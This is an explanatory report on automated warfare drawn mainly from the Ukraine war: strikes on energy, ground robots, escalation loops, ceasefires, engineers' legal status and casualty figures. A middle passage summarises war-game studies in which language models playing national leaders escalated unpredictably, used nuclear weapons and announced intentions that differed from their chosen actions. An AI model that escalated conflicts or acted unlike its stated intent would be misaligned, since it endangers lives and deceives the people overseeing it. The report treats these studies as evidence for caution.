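Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power system are the clearest current example. They damaged or destroyed about 80 per cent of the country's generating capacity in the winter of 2025–26, according to estimates in Fakti's *Russian strikes hit Ukraine’s energy system* (2026). Millions of people were at times without heating or power in freezing weather. Russia began another campaign in late September 2026, before the heating season.

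On 3 November Russia carried out its largest attack of the year on Ukrainian energy. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (2026) reports strikes in ten regions and says that one company had to stop generating at three power plants. Many residents had begun to leave Kyiv. A week later Russia struck six major substations in a single night. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia strikes 6 major power substations, causing outages across Ukraine* explains that damage to a big substation can black out places far away, because substations change the voltage of electricity and pass it on. Kyiv switched off its streetlights to save power, and a strike on a heating facility in Kryvyi Rih left apartment buildings without heat.

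Drones can prolong a blackout without hitting any more electrical equipment, because further attacks make repairs slower and more dangerous. In Sloviansk, a Russian drone hit a repair crew at work and injured one member, according to UA.News' *Russia has attacked energy infrastructure, causing power outages in eight regions* (2026). Air-raid alerts also kept crews from working.

Russia's aim appears to go beyond weakening the army. EMPR's *Russian Drones Massively Attack Energy Facilities in Several Regions, Ukrenergo Says* describes a partial copy of an alleged Russian plan, with calculations of how many missiles, drones and bombs Russia would need to cut off electricity, heating, water and sewage services in major cities. Journalists obtained the copy from sources in Ukraine's defence forces, who had an interest in releasing it. But the Institute for the Study of War, an American research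 group, also thinks Russia wants to make life so unbearable that Ukraine capitulates.

The institute believes that Ukrainian battlefield gains in 2026 pushed Russia towards this strategy. That would fit both Gartzke's account of a losing side that widens its targets and Downes's account of desperation. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Russia had already attacked the power system the previous winter. An absence of human soldiers can't explain the strategy either, since both armies still have many people at the front. Cheap long-range drones have made such a campaign easier to sustain, but states can want to wage one even without an automated army.

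Ukraine has concentrated its attacks on Russian oil. By 18 November they had disrupted or halted 15 of Russia's 35 largest refineries, which have about 54 per cent of the country's refining capacity, according to Reuters figures in RMF24's *Ukraińcy trafiają tysiąc kilometrów od frontu. Kolejna ciężka noc dla Rosjan*. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the attacks reduced the oil revenue Russia uses to pay for the war and that "Russia must choose peace", The Irish Times' *Ukraine strikes Russian oil refineries in ‘long range’ attacks* (2026) reports. He presented the attacks as both serving a military purpose and putting pressure on the Russian government.

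Refineries are easier to justify as military targets than a city's heating system, because armies run on diesel. Lawyers disagree about whether the money a facility earns for a war makes it a lawful target. Strikes on lawful targets still affect civilians. Russia has had fuel shortages, and falling drone debris killed a woman in her apartment building during an attack on the Kirishi refinery, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine hits major Russian refinery as Moscow strikes power grid* (2026). Ukraine has also hit power plants. In Nevinnomyssk, drones damaged one that supplies a maker of explosives components, and the city moved all its schools to remote learning, according to UNN's *From Stavropol Krai to Bashkortostan* (2026).

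By late November, neither campaign had made the other government give in, but Ukraine's refinery attacks had given it something to bargain with. Ukraine paused them for two weeks in October, which media reports linked to a demand from President Donald Trump. Zelensky offered to stop them if Washington supplied missiles for Patriot air-defence systems. The danger to civilians depends less on whether such campaigns work than on whether governments keep expecting them to.

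### How automated forces could spare civilians

An army of machines could make towns safer by keeping soldiers out of them. Troops need places to sleep, eat and shelter, and they often use civilian buildings, which then become targets. Machines can be kept in a field or a container. Fewer soldiers in a town would also mean fewer chances for looting, rape or revenge killings. Gartzke grants that if machines replace people and fight where few people live, deaths could fall dramatically.

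Arkin's argument about the patient robot applies particularly well to house-to-house fighting, where soldiers who hear movement behind a door may throw in a grenade. A commander with robots can send one through the door instead, accepting that a gunman may destroy it, so that a family inside would survive. The commander could also send a cheap reconnaissance drone to look at a suspicious lorry before using an attack drone.

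This advantage depends on an army having machines to spare and using them to check targets. Suppose that it loses one drone in every five checks, and that one lorry in 20 turns out to be civilian. The army then loses an average of four drones for every civilian lorry it avoids hitting. That is a very small loss compared with several lives, but a unit with ten drones left and an assault approaching might skip the checks.

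An automated force could also protect civilians by winning quickly. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes argues that the United States and its allies could avoid deliberately targeting civilians in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 because they rapidly defeated a much weaker enemy. If one automated force found a flaw in the other's software or communications, it might disable thousands of machines in a few days. The losing government could not quickly replace them with conscripts, and might make peace before either side besieged a city. This could happen between evenly matched powers, but only if one lost its ability to fight on equal terms. If both sides can repair the flaw within weeks, the war may continue with better software.

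Armies have sometimes expelled or killed inhabitants to deprive an enemy of future soldiers. Gartzke also suggests that victors would have less reason to do this if military strength came mainly from automated factories. They would have more reason to destroy the factories, but that would still be better for civilians if few people worked there and the attack didn't cut off essential services.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the American naval paper, goes further and argues that armed forces should adopt these weapons above all because they will save lives. The benefits for soldiers may well be large. Civilians would benefit only if the deaths avoided in streets and houses outnumbered any additional deaths from attacks on factories, power and water. Nobody can yet calculate whether they would, because both numbers depend on what commanders choose to attack.

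### Would war start more easily?

Cheaper fighting can remove a settlement that both sides would otherwise prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute something worth $V = 100$ to each. State A thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning it in a war ($p_A$), while state B puts A's chance at 45 per cent ($p_B$). If war would cost them $c_A$ and $c_B$, both prefer a settlement that gives A a share $s$ when

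$$p_A V - c_A \le s \le p_B V + c_B$$

If each side would lose 20 by fighting, both would accept any settlement that gives A between 45 and 65. If automation cuts that loss to 5, A wants at least 60 and B will offer at most 50, so they cannot settle. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that states know roughly how much they would lose in a war. An automated war that spread to power stations and cities could do far more damage than either government expected.

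RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model of major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons might make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting, or increasing the political benefits. None of these effects is guaranteed. The dissertation recommends that the United States work on winning and on mobilising more cheaply, which would make its promises to defend others more credible, instead of trying to reduce the economic cost of fighting. It also finds that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for intervention in a proposed scenario. This is some reason to doubt that voters will always welcome a war because robots would fight it, but the result covers only one scenario in one country.

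### When automated forces react to each other

Automated forces could escalate a war or crisis faster than either government intends. CNAS's *When ‘Killer Robots’ Declare War* (2015) warns about automated systems using a harmless case from 2011, in which the price of a textbook about flies passed 23.6 million dollars on Amazon. Two sellers' programs were setting prices based on each other's. One set its price slightly below its rival's, the other about 27 per cent above, and neither had an upper limit.

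Military software could get into a similar loop. Suppose that side A's software answers each attack with 1.2 times as many machines as the enemy used, and side B's software answers with 1.1 times as many. Each full exchange multiplies the size of the attack by 1.2 × 1.1, or 1.32, so a clash that starts with 10 machines grows to about 160 after ten exchanges. If each exchange takes two minutes, that growth takes 20 minutes, and leaders may not yet have agreed on what started the clash. A fixed limit on the number of machines, or a rule that the reply must be smaller than the attack, would break the loop. But a commander might worry that the enemy would learn the limit and send one more machine than it allows.

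Leaders also use military movements as signals, such as holding aircraft back to show restraint or moving ships closer as a warning. Software that measures only range and speed could mistake the warning for the start of an attack. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommended that defence planners assess how each new system and way of using it might cause escalation, and run more war games. It also suggested studying past cases in which autonomous systems attacked friendly forces or civilians by mistake.

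Researchers have since run war games in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues simulated eight fictional countries, each controlled by a copy of the same model. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from a list of actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

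Those models are long out of date, but newer ones were no more cautious in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other as leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered.

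These results are a good reason not to let a language model decide how to respond to a crisis, but they are weaker evidence about automated forces. The models were playing a written game in which nobody could die, and their choices depended partly on the scenarios and options that the researchers gave them. The software that steers a drone onto a tank works quite differently and doesn't decide whether to start a nuclear war. The games are most relevant to systems that would advise leaders or plan whole campaigns.

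### Stopping the machines after a ceasefire

A ceasefire works only if the order to stop reaches every weapon. Soldiers who miss the order can still notice that the shelling has ended, see a white flag or hear the news on an enemy loudspeaker. An autonomous weapon that has lost its radio link will keep following its last instructions. If a side has 20,000 armed machines in the field and 99.5 per cent of them shut down, 100 remain dangerous.

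The danger depends on how long a machine can stay active. Most short-range drones in the air would run out of battery within an hour. A ground robot guarding a road, a drone parked at the roadside in ambush or an armed boat on standby might stay active for days or longer. Mines already cause this problem, as they did during the local ceasefire near Oleshky. Unlike a mine, a mobile weapon might have moved since its owner last recorded its position, so the people who come to disarm it would not know where to look.

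One solution is a timer that disarms the weapon unless it receives a new instruction. There is a precedent in a 1907 treaty, which forbids unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. The treaty also obliges states to do their utmost to remove their mines at the end of a war. But a timer short enough to protect civilians may be too short for a commander, who won't want defences to switch off after one hour if jamming regularly lasts six.

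A stop signal has a similar weakness, because the enemy could fake it. The machine has to check that the order is genuine, and it may fail to act on a real one if its codes are out of date or its receiver is damaged. Both sides could reduce the risk by exchanging maps of where their machines are operating and keeping people away from those areas. They would also need a direct line between their headquarters. If a forgotten robot kills six soldiers on the second day of a ceasefire, the other side has to decide quickly whether it was an accident, and its own machines may already have fired back.

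## What work would be left for human soldiers?

By late 2026, remotely driven robots carried much of the ammunition, food and water to Ukrainian infantry on parts of the front, and some had attacked Russian positions with no infantry beside them. People still planned those attacks, steered and repaired the robots, guarded the prisoners and occupied the ground. An automated force would probably still need people for most of these jobs, but fewer people would have to work within reach of the enemy.

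The table gives a rough judgement of how far machines have taken over each job in a ground force, based mainly on Ukraine's experience.

| Job | What machines do in late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Much of the watching near the front | Pilot drones and interpret video |
| Striking | Cause most casualties | Choose most targets |
| Carrying supplies | Most of it in some units | Load, drive remotely and unload |
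| Laying and clearing mines | Much of it in some units | Plan routes and deal with the mines that remain |
| Evacuating the wounded | Most of the transport in one corps | Give first aid, lift and treat patients |
| Assaulting | Often go first, seldom alone | Pilot the machines and follow them |
| Holding ground | A few positions | Nearly all of it |
| Taking prisoners | Lead them out | Accept the surrender, search and guard |
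| Dealing with civilians | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Repair | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Command | Sort information | Decide what to do |

### Supplies, mines and the wounded

Short-range drones have made it too dangerous to drive lorries through much of the kill zone, so Ukrainian units send small wheeled or tracked robots instead. These usually carry 200 to 300 kilograms, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). Their reported missions grew more than tenfold in 11 months:

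| Month | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---:|
| November 2025 | 2,931 |
| December 2025 | 5,251 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| July 2026 | 19,969 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |

The 2025 figures come from Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (2026), and the January to July figures come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). The October figure comes from the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), which also reports that the vast majority of missions are simple supply runs.

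It also explains that units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend them on equipment, which gives them a reason to report every trip. In Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*, the defence minister says that the number of units reporting missions rose from 117 to 230 in five months of 2026. Monthly missions nearly doubled over roughly the same period, from 7,511 to 14,059. Monthly missions per unit fell from about 64 to 61, so the growth came from more units using robots, or reporting that they did.

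Some units depend heavily on robots. Ukraine's Third Army Corps says robots meet up to 80 per cent of its infantry's needs at the front and carry out 90 per cent of evacuation tasks, according to Fakty's *Наземні роботи закривають до 80% потреб піхоти Третього корпусу на передовій* (2026). By 21 September its robots had completed more than 15,700 missions and delivered about 3,300 tonnes. That is about 210 kilograms per mission, as much as seven soldiers could move carrying 30 kilograms each. In the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, a Ukrainian colonel puts the robots' share of one brigade's front-line logistics at 70 per cent. These percentages all come from the units themselves, and units that are enthusiastic about robots are more likely to publish them.

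A robot can drive a wounded soldier to the rear, but someone has to stop the bleeding and lift him aboard if he can't climb on himself.

Robots have also taken over some of the most dangerous work of sappers, the soldiers who lay and clear mines. During Operation Vivaldi, an offensive near the town of Lyman that Ukraine made public in September 2026, the Third Army Corps used robots to clear 30 kilometres of routes in two nights. The corps says that two companies of sappers would have needed a week and that it lost no sappers, according to Censor.NET's *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles*. The article doesn't give the number of people who operated and repaired the robots, so the labour saved is unknown. Robots remove about 60 per cent of the anti-personnel mines in the corps's area, leaving many for people to clear. One robot crew can also lay mines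 along up to 200 metres of ground a day.

Flying drones do much of the scouting and most of the striking, usually with a human pilot. Kirichenko (2025), of the Henry Jackson Society, estimates that they cause 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties in Ukraine. Armed ground robots add comparatively little, but they can reach places that would be very dangerous for soldiers. RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) describes how a Ukrainian brigade reportedly used an uncrewed boat in July 2026 to land a robot on the occupied Kinburn Spit, where it opened fire on Russian positions.

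### Assaults without infantry

In December 2024, near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade carried out the first known robot-only ground assault. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* reports a brigade spokesperson's statement that robots and flying drones destroyed Russian positions without infantry.

The attack took far longer to prepare than to carry out. The brigade's commander gave his units a week to organise it, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault* reports that about five to seven people planned the attack at first, and more joined when rehearsals began. The planners had to find out how quickly each type of ground robot could cross different terrain. The units rehearsed three times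 and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours before the attack.

Each drone had its own pilot. The pilots sat in different places and followed the battle on a shared video feed. Aerial drones and ground robots attacked together for one or two hours. One robot got stuck in the mud, and the unit later recovered it. Infantry moved in as soon as the ground robots had finished, and Ukrainian troops still held the position in February 2025.

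In a second case, Russian soldiers surrendered to machines. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced in July 2025 that it had taken a fortified treeline in Kharkiv region, where earlier assaults had failed. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* bases its account on the brigade's video and interviews with its operators. A short-range drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines blew up at the entrance to a dugout. The dugout was still partly standing, so the operators were ordered to hit it again. As a second robot approached, two surviving soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. A pilot flew a small reconnaissance drone down to them and used its movements to guide them. They followed it and lay on the ground. Ukrainian infantry then entered the treeline and secured it within about 15 minutes.

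The two men survived because people were watching the video. The operators had orders to strike again, but they read the sign and stopped the attack. An autonomous weapon would have needed software that could recognise a piece of cardboard as an offer to surrender. Even if that software had worked perfectly, the weapon could not have searched the prisoners for weapons, bandaged them or guarded them overnight.

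In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had taken a position without infantry for the first time in the war, and that its defenders had surrendered. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* notes that he didn't name the operation and suggests it was a December attack by the Khartiia Brigade, though the surrender sounds more like an operation by the 3rd Assault Brigade. His announcement is therefore weak evidence of a new success.

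Operation Vivaldi used robots on a much larger scale, but together with other forces. Heavy drones dropped explosive robots up to ten kilometres behind Russian lines. Artillery and other drones attacked command posts and river crossings, while electronic warfare and air defence kept Russian drones from observing the operation. *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) emphasises that soldiers then rode in on armoured trucks to take and hold the ground. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) lists many other jobs that robots did in the operation, including jamming, deception and guarding the flanks. Ryan sees robots as adding to the usual mixture of infantry, armour and artillery, not replacing it.

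A larger robot-only assault failed in the autumn of 2026. Forces News' *Twenty-eight robots, but no soldiers* describes footage released by a Russian unit, which claims that 28 Ukrainian ground robots attacked its positions near Lyman. Eighteen reportedly carried pairs of anti-tank weapons, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight each carried about 20 kilograms of explosives. Russia says it destroyed them all. The Russians had a reason to exaggerate, but if their account is accurate, Ukraine lost a platoon's worth of robots and apparently no assault troops.

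### Who holds the ground?

The best evidence that robots can hold a position is an armed Ukrainian robot, the Droid TW 12.7, which reportedly held one for about 45 days. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) describes soldiers operating it remotely for two days at a time. People presumably had to recharge and reload it in between. A robot with a machine gun can stop soldiers from walking up a path, which may be enough on an empty stretch of front, but it can't rebuild a collapsed trench or clean mud off its own camera. Holding one position for 45 days is also little evidence that robots could hold a whole line.

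An inhabited town is harder to control with machines alone. Under the 1907 Hague Regulations, an army that occupies enemy territory must restore and maintain public order and safety as far as possible. Its soldiers or officials have to investigate murders, decide who gets scarce water, and work out whether a man with a shotgun is a looter or a shopkeeper. Cameras and drones can help with patrols, but residents also need a person they can explain themselves or complain to.

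Controlling an occupied population can take many people. The US Army's 2006 counter-insurgency manual gave 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants as a common minimum, while warning that the right number depends on the situation. At that ratio, a city of 300,000 would need 6,000 troops. Nobody has shown how many of them could be replaced by robots. An army that only wants to keep the enemy out of an empty area might manage with very few people on the ground, but one that wants to annex and govern a province probably could not.

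### How many people does a machine need?

Armies publish little about how they staff their drone and robot units. The clearest figure comes from an officer who told the Kyiv Independent that the Lyptsi assault involved fewer than 100 soldiers and around 30 drones. That is up to about 3.3 soldiers per drone. The soldier count includes pilots, planners, logisticians and support staff, but apparently not the infantry who moved in afterwards.

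The ratio is uncertain because accounts of the attack give different numbers of machines. The same article also mentions dozens of reconnaissance drones, and if there were 60 machines in all, there would have been fewer than two people for each. The attack was also a first attempt and was rehearsed three times, so it may have needed more planning than a routine attack would.

Supply robots need less supervision. The Lowy Institute reports that one Ukrainian unit used a single Termit robot for 18 trips in a month, and that it spent 88.5 hours moving. That is just under five hours a trip, and one driver could cover it in about 11 eight-hour shifts. If all of October's 31,398 missions had taken as long, they would have required roughly 154,000 hours of driving, or the work of about 960 people at 160 hours a month. That is a small part of a large army, although the real missions varied and the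 estimate leaves out everybody who loaded, repaired or watched over the robots.

A guard robot needs at least three operators working eight-hour shifts if somebody has to watch its video around the clock, and more if they get days off. That may be as many people as it replaced in the trench, but they can sit somewhere much safer.

Autonomy mainly reduces the number of operators. The number of people in a unit, $P$, is roughly

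$$P = M\left(\frac{1}{k} + t\right) + c$$

where $M$ is the number of machines, $k$ is how many of them one operator controls, $t$ is the number of loaders, drivers and technicians per machine, and $c$ is the number of planners and analysts. Suppose that a unit has 30 machines with one operator each, 1.5 support staff per machine and 20 planners and analysts. Only the 30 machines and their 30 operators resemble the reported figures from Lyptsi, and the rest is invented. The unit needs 95 people. If software lets one operator control ten machines, it needs 68, or 28 per cent fewer. Even with no operators at all, it would still need 65.

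The army might keep all of its original 95 people. With ten machines per operator, they could run 46 machines instead of 30. Autonomy would then produce a larger force and more attacks.

The United States Army tried this kind of supervision in a resupply exercise in Hawaii. People in Rhode Island, more than 8,000 kilometres away, controlled uncrewed boats that brought a ground robot to a port. A local harbourmaster took over for the landing, and an operator in Arizona drove the robot to its destination. In *Redefining Logistics*, Jones (2025) quotes an army planner impressed by how "one Soldier can control many" boats. But following ten armed machines through a battle is much harder. In the exercise, soldiers had planned the missions beforehand, and nobody was shooting at the boats.

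### Supervisors, infantry or a reserve?

Some military thinkers expect most soldiers to become supervisors and technicians. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, has predicted that units using ground robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026 and eventually up to 80 per cent fewer. The analyst Michael Kofman, whom Kirichenko cites, stresses that machines break down and need people to repair, maintain and redeploy them. Paul Lushenko of the U.S. Army War College has considered a more radical change in which AI would direct patrols and air and sea battles. He thinks this change would require new career fields and a different command structure.

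Ukraine has already created ground-robot units in nearly all its combat brigades, according to Fakty, and it certified its first schools for robot operators in 2025. These changes show a growing demand for operators, but they don't confirm Biletskyi's figure of 30 per cent. Checking it would require comparing how much infantry similar units need with and without robots, and no such comparison has been published.

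Earlier forecasts of this kind give some reason for caution. *Ghost in the Machine* cites a 2017 prediction by the British intelligence analyst John Bassett that the American military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. That year has passed, and the United States still relies on more than a million service members. In 2014 an American general suggested that robots could replace a quarter of the country's troops by 2030, which also looks ambitious.

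Others argue that infantry will remain necessary because only people can take and keep territory. Biletskyi himself says that "infantry wins wars" and that robots go first to protect it. He can consistently hold both views, since an army might need far fewer infantry and still be unable to win without them. Ayeza Areej, who wrote the RealClearDefense article, also considers soldiers indispensable for capturing and occupying ground. Ferguson, in *Ghost in the Machine*, cites the American general Matthew Ridgway, who warned in the 1950s that relying on aircraft and ships could lead to a loss of control on the ground that only large numbers of foot soldiers could reverse.

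The assaults in Ukraine support this view so far. Infantry moved in after the machines both at Lyptsi and in the treeline where the Russians surrendered. But both operations used early, remotely driven robots, whose limits may not apply to later machines. Better batteries and weapons could make robots more useful on an empty front, but they would do much less to help an army govern a city.

The third expectation is that people will become a reserve for when machines run out, lose their links because of jamming or fight to a stalemate, as Ferguson predicts. Something similar may already be happening with Russian supplies. Ukraine says it has hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that these losses force Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The claim is plausible, but it comes from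 Russia's enemy and doesn't match the Ukrainian General Staff's list, which has only 3,213 Russian ground robots since 2022. Some of the difference could be robots that drones hit but did not destroy.

The faster an army loses machines, the sooner it needs its reserve. By late August 2026, Ukraine had ordered more than 22,000 ground robots that year. If it kept up October's pace of missions and lost five robots in every 100 missions, a hypothetical rate, it would lose about 1,570 a month, and 22,000 would last 14 months. At ten losses per 100 missions, they would last seven months. Jamming could create a shortage much faster, because it could leave an army unable to steer thousands of its robots for a week.

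A reserve of soldiers is useful only if it exists before the machines fail. According to Ferguson, the American armed forces missed their 2023 recruiting goals by a combined 41,000 people, and the British Army has shrunk from 109,600 soldiers to 76,950 since 2000. A country that cut its infantry further because it trusted its robots might have to replace those robots with poorly trained conscripts. Soldiers could therefore spend the start of a long war between rival powers mostly supervising machines, but many of them could be back in trenches by the end.

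### Who would serve?

Robot units need people who can solve technical problems quickly. The commander of the ground-robot platoon at Lyptsi, a 22-year-old with the call sign "Happy", had trained as a military engineer. He and his soldiers had no expertise in drones at first, but learned to use, repair and modify the robots within a few months. An officer who advises such units said that ability mattered more than rank, and that an ordinary soldier might do better work than a senior officer.

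Operators don't need to carry heavy loads over long distances, so an army could recruit people it would reject as infantry, such as older volunteers or soldiers who have lost a leg. But operators do need training. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, told Kirichenko that poorly trained "build-your-own" drone kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed.

Safer jobs could make it easier to find recruits, though the army would have to compete with civilian employers for programmers and electronics technicians. Infantry could become harder to recruit. If everybody with useful technical skills can work in a bunker or another city, the remaining front-line jobs will go disproportionately to people without those skills, who would bear most of the danger.

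### When an engineer becomes a target

An automated force also depends on civilians who design, repair and update its machines. The more directly their work contributes to a particular attack, the more likely they are to lose their legal protection as civilians.

Civilians lose it only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and the ICRC uses a three-part test for what counts as a direct part. The person's act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to kill, injure or destroy. It must cause that harm directly, or form an essential part of a specific operation that does. And the person must be acting in support of one side against the other. The ICRC's interpretation isn't binding, and some states would treat a wider range of acts as direct participation. Applying it to engineers gives roughly these results:

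| What a civilian engineer does | Is it a direct part in the fighting? |
|---|---|
| Designs or builds robots in a factory | No |
| Repairs robots at a depot far from the front | Usually not |
| Sends out a general software update | Probably not, but open to dispute |
| Adjusts a robot at the front for tonight's assault | Probably |
| Changes a weapon's target profile during an attack | Almost certainly |
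| Takes over the controls and fires | Yes |

The hardest cases involve software. An engineer who makes recognition software better at detecting tanks in snow is helping the war effort in general, like someone who designs a better gun sight. If she writes the same update overnight because a brigade needs it to attack a particular column at dawn, her work may count as part of that attack. The work itself is the same in both cases, so an enemy would struggle to tell them apart, and when in doubt must treat her as a civilian.

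An engineer who keeps her civilian status can still be in danger. The enemy may lawfully bomb the drone factory where she works, within the usual limits of proportionality and precaution, but may not attack her at home.

A civilian engineer who takes a direct part in the fighting can also be put on trial for it if the enemy captures her, whereas a soldier can't be tried merely for fighting lawfully. The Third Geneva Convention entitles contractors authorised to accompany an army to prisoner-of-war status, but this doesn't give them a soldier's right to take part in combat.

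An army could enlist its civilian engineers to give them a soldier's immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war, but the enemy could then legally attack them at any time, including while they slept at home hundreds of kilometres from the front.

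## Would fewer soldiers be killed?

Replacing a tank crew with software takes three or four people out of the heaviest fighting. But drones can find and kill people many kilometres behind the front, including the operators, drivers and technicians whom an automated force still needs. Whether fewer soldiers die depends on which effect is larger. In Ukraine the danger has clearly spread over a wider area, and any saving in lives is hard to find in the casualty figures, except perhaps on the Ukrainian side.

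### Fewer people in a larger danger area

Suppose a crewed force loses 40 vehicles in a battle. Each has a crew of three, and half of the crew members die, so the force loses 60 people. An uncrewed force fighting the same battle loses 400 machines with nobody aboard, but it keeps 1,000 people inside a wider kill zone. If 8 per cent of them die, it loses 80 people.

| Invented case | People at risk | Share who die | Deaths |
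|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crewed force | 120 | 50% | 60 |
| Uncrewed force | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |
| Uncrewed force with half its people out of range | 500 | 8% | 40 |

The uncrewed force loses fewer people than the crewed one if it keeps fewer than 750 people in the kill zone, or if it digs the 1,000 in well enough that less than 6 per cent of them die. In the example, the enemy cannot reach the crewed force's drivers and mechanics. If it could, and killed 20 of them, each force would lose 80 people.

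### How far back is a soldier safe?

Artillery could already reach 20 kilometres or more, but gunners seldom fired at a single moving lorry they could not see. A drone pilot can see the lorry and follow it. In October 2025 Kirichenko described a Ukrainian plan for a kill zone 15 kilometres deep, with hopes of extending it to 40. By early 2026 the zone was 15 to 20 kilometres deep, according to 112.ua's *FPV Drones Account for Over 80% of Russian Casualties* (2026), which relies on a Ukrainian broadcaster. Nobody seems to have measured the depth independently, and it must vary with the weather, the terrain and the skill of the units on each side.

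Russian drones threaten the Ukrainian rear in the same way. In the summer of 2025 they were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, according to a soldier cited by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). Troops there had to carry supplies on foot. Walking 15 kilometres takes almost four hours, while a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour takes 15 minutes, so troops without lorries spent far longer in danger. Supply robots have since taken over some of these journeys.

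Drone pilots are at risk partly because the limited range of their drones keeps them near the front. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, quotes a Ukrainian whose modified quadcopters can fly 15 kilometres out and 15 back. To watch a road 10 kilometres beyond the front, he has to be within 5 kilometres of the front, where enemy drones can reach him. Molloy's claim that drones deliver their effects "at no risk to the operator" is therefore too strong.

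A trained crew is also a more valuable target than its drone, because destroying a drone that costs a few hundred dollars prevents one attack, while killing its pilot may prevent dozens. Hunting Ukrainian crews is one of the specialities of Russia's Rubikon drone units, and the Ukrainian attack on the warehouses near Borysivka was aimed at a Russian crew. The enemy can trace a pilot's radio signals or follow a drone home, so crews try to avoid being found by placing the antenna well away from their shelter. Neither army publishes the death rate among its drone crews, so it is impossible to say whether the 8 per cent in the example is too high or too low.

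More autonomy could make drone crews safer. A drone that needs no radio link can start from further back, and its crew can leave as soon as it is in the air. But Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects some people to stay near the front. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that robots will still need human judgement for some tasks, and that short-range links are easier to protect than long-range ones. His argument applies much less to a drone that needs no instructions during a battle, such as one sent to blow up a known fuel depot.

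### Why a wound has become more dangerous

The Kyiv Independent (2026) reports that short-range drones attack evacuation teams as well as infantry, and that wounded soldiers can wait hours for treatment. Delay can raise the death toll even if the number of soldiers hit stays the same. For example, if drones hit 100 soldiers, kill 20 outright, and 5 per cent of the other 80 die later, the toll is 24. If long waits raise that share to 25 per cent, the toll is 40. Evacuation robots can shorten the wait, but a second drone may attack the robot or the soldier it is carrying.

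Some Ukrainian figures suggest that most Russian casualties now die. Ukraine's commander-in-chief put Russian casualties in 2025 at 416,550, including about 110,000 deaths, or 26 per cent. But Euromaidan Press (2026), which reports his figures, estimates that perhaps 26,200 of about 39,300 Russian casualties in June 2026 were deaths, or 67 per cent. Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps gives the same proportion for its sector, with 6,753 Russians killed and 3,316 wounded, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'One regiment a day'* (2026).

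These counts probably exaggerate the change. A drone's camera can record a body on a road, but it may miss a wounded man who crawls into a cellar. The commander's estimate for 2025 also conflicts with the ratio of killed to wounded that he gave for 2024. The share of casualties who die has plausibly risen, because evacuation is slower and drones can return to attack the wounded, but the size of the rise is unknown.

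### What share of casualties do drones cause?

Most estimates attribute 70 to 80 per cent of casualties in the Ukraine war to drones. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, gives that range for Russian casualties. Latvia's intelligence service gives it for both armies, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Molloy puts the share at about 80 per cent, and Euromaidan Press at up to 90 per cent.

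Several of these estimates may come from the same Ukrainian counts. RBC-Ukraine's *Втрати армії РФ убитими і пораненими можуть перевищувати 2 млн* (2026) reports Ukraine's claim that its drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026. Ukraine's General Staff claims about 381,000 Russian casualties from all causes by the end of October. The first figure is 79 per cent of the second, but this shows only that two Ukrainian claims are consistent.

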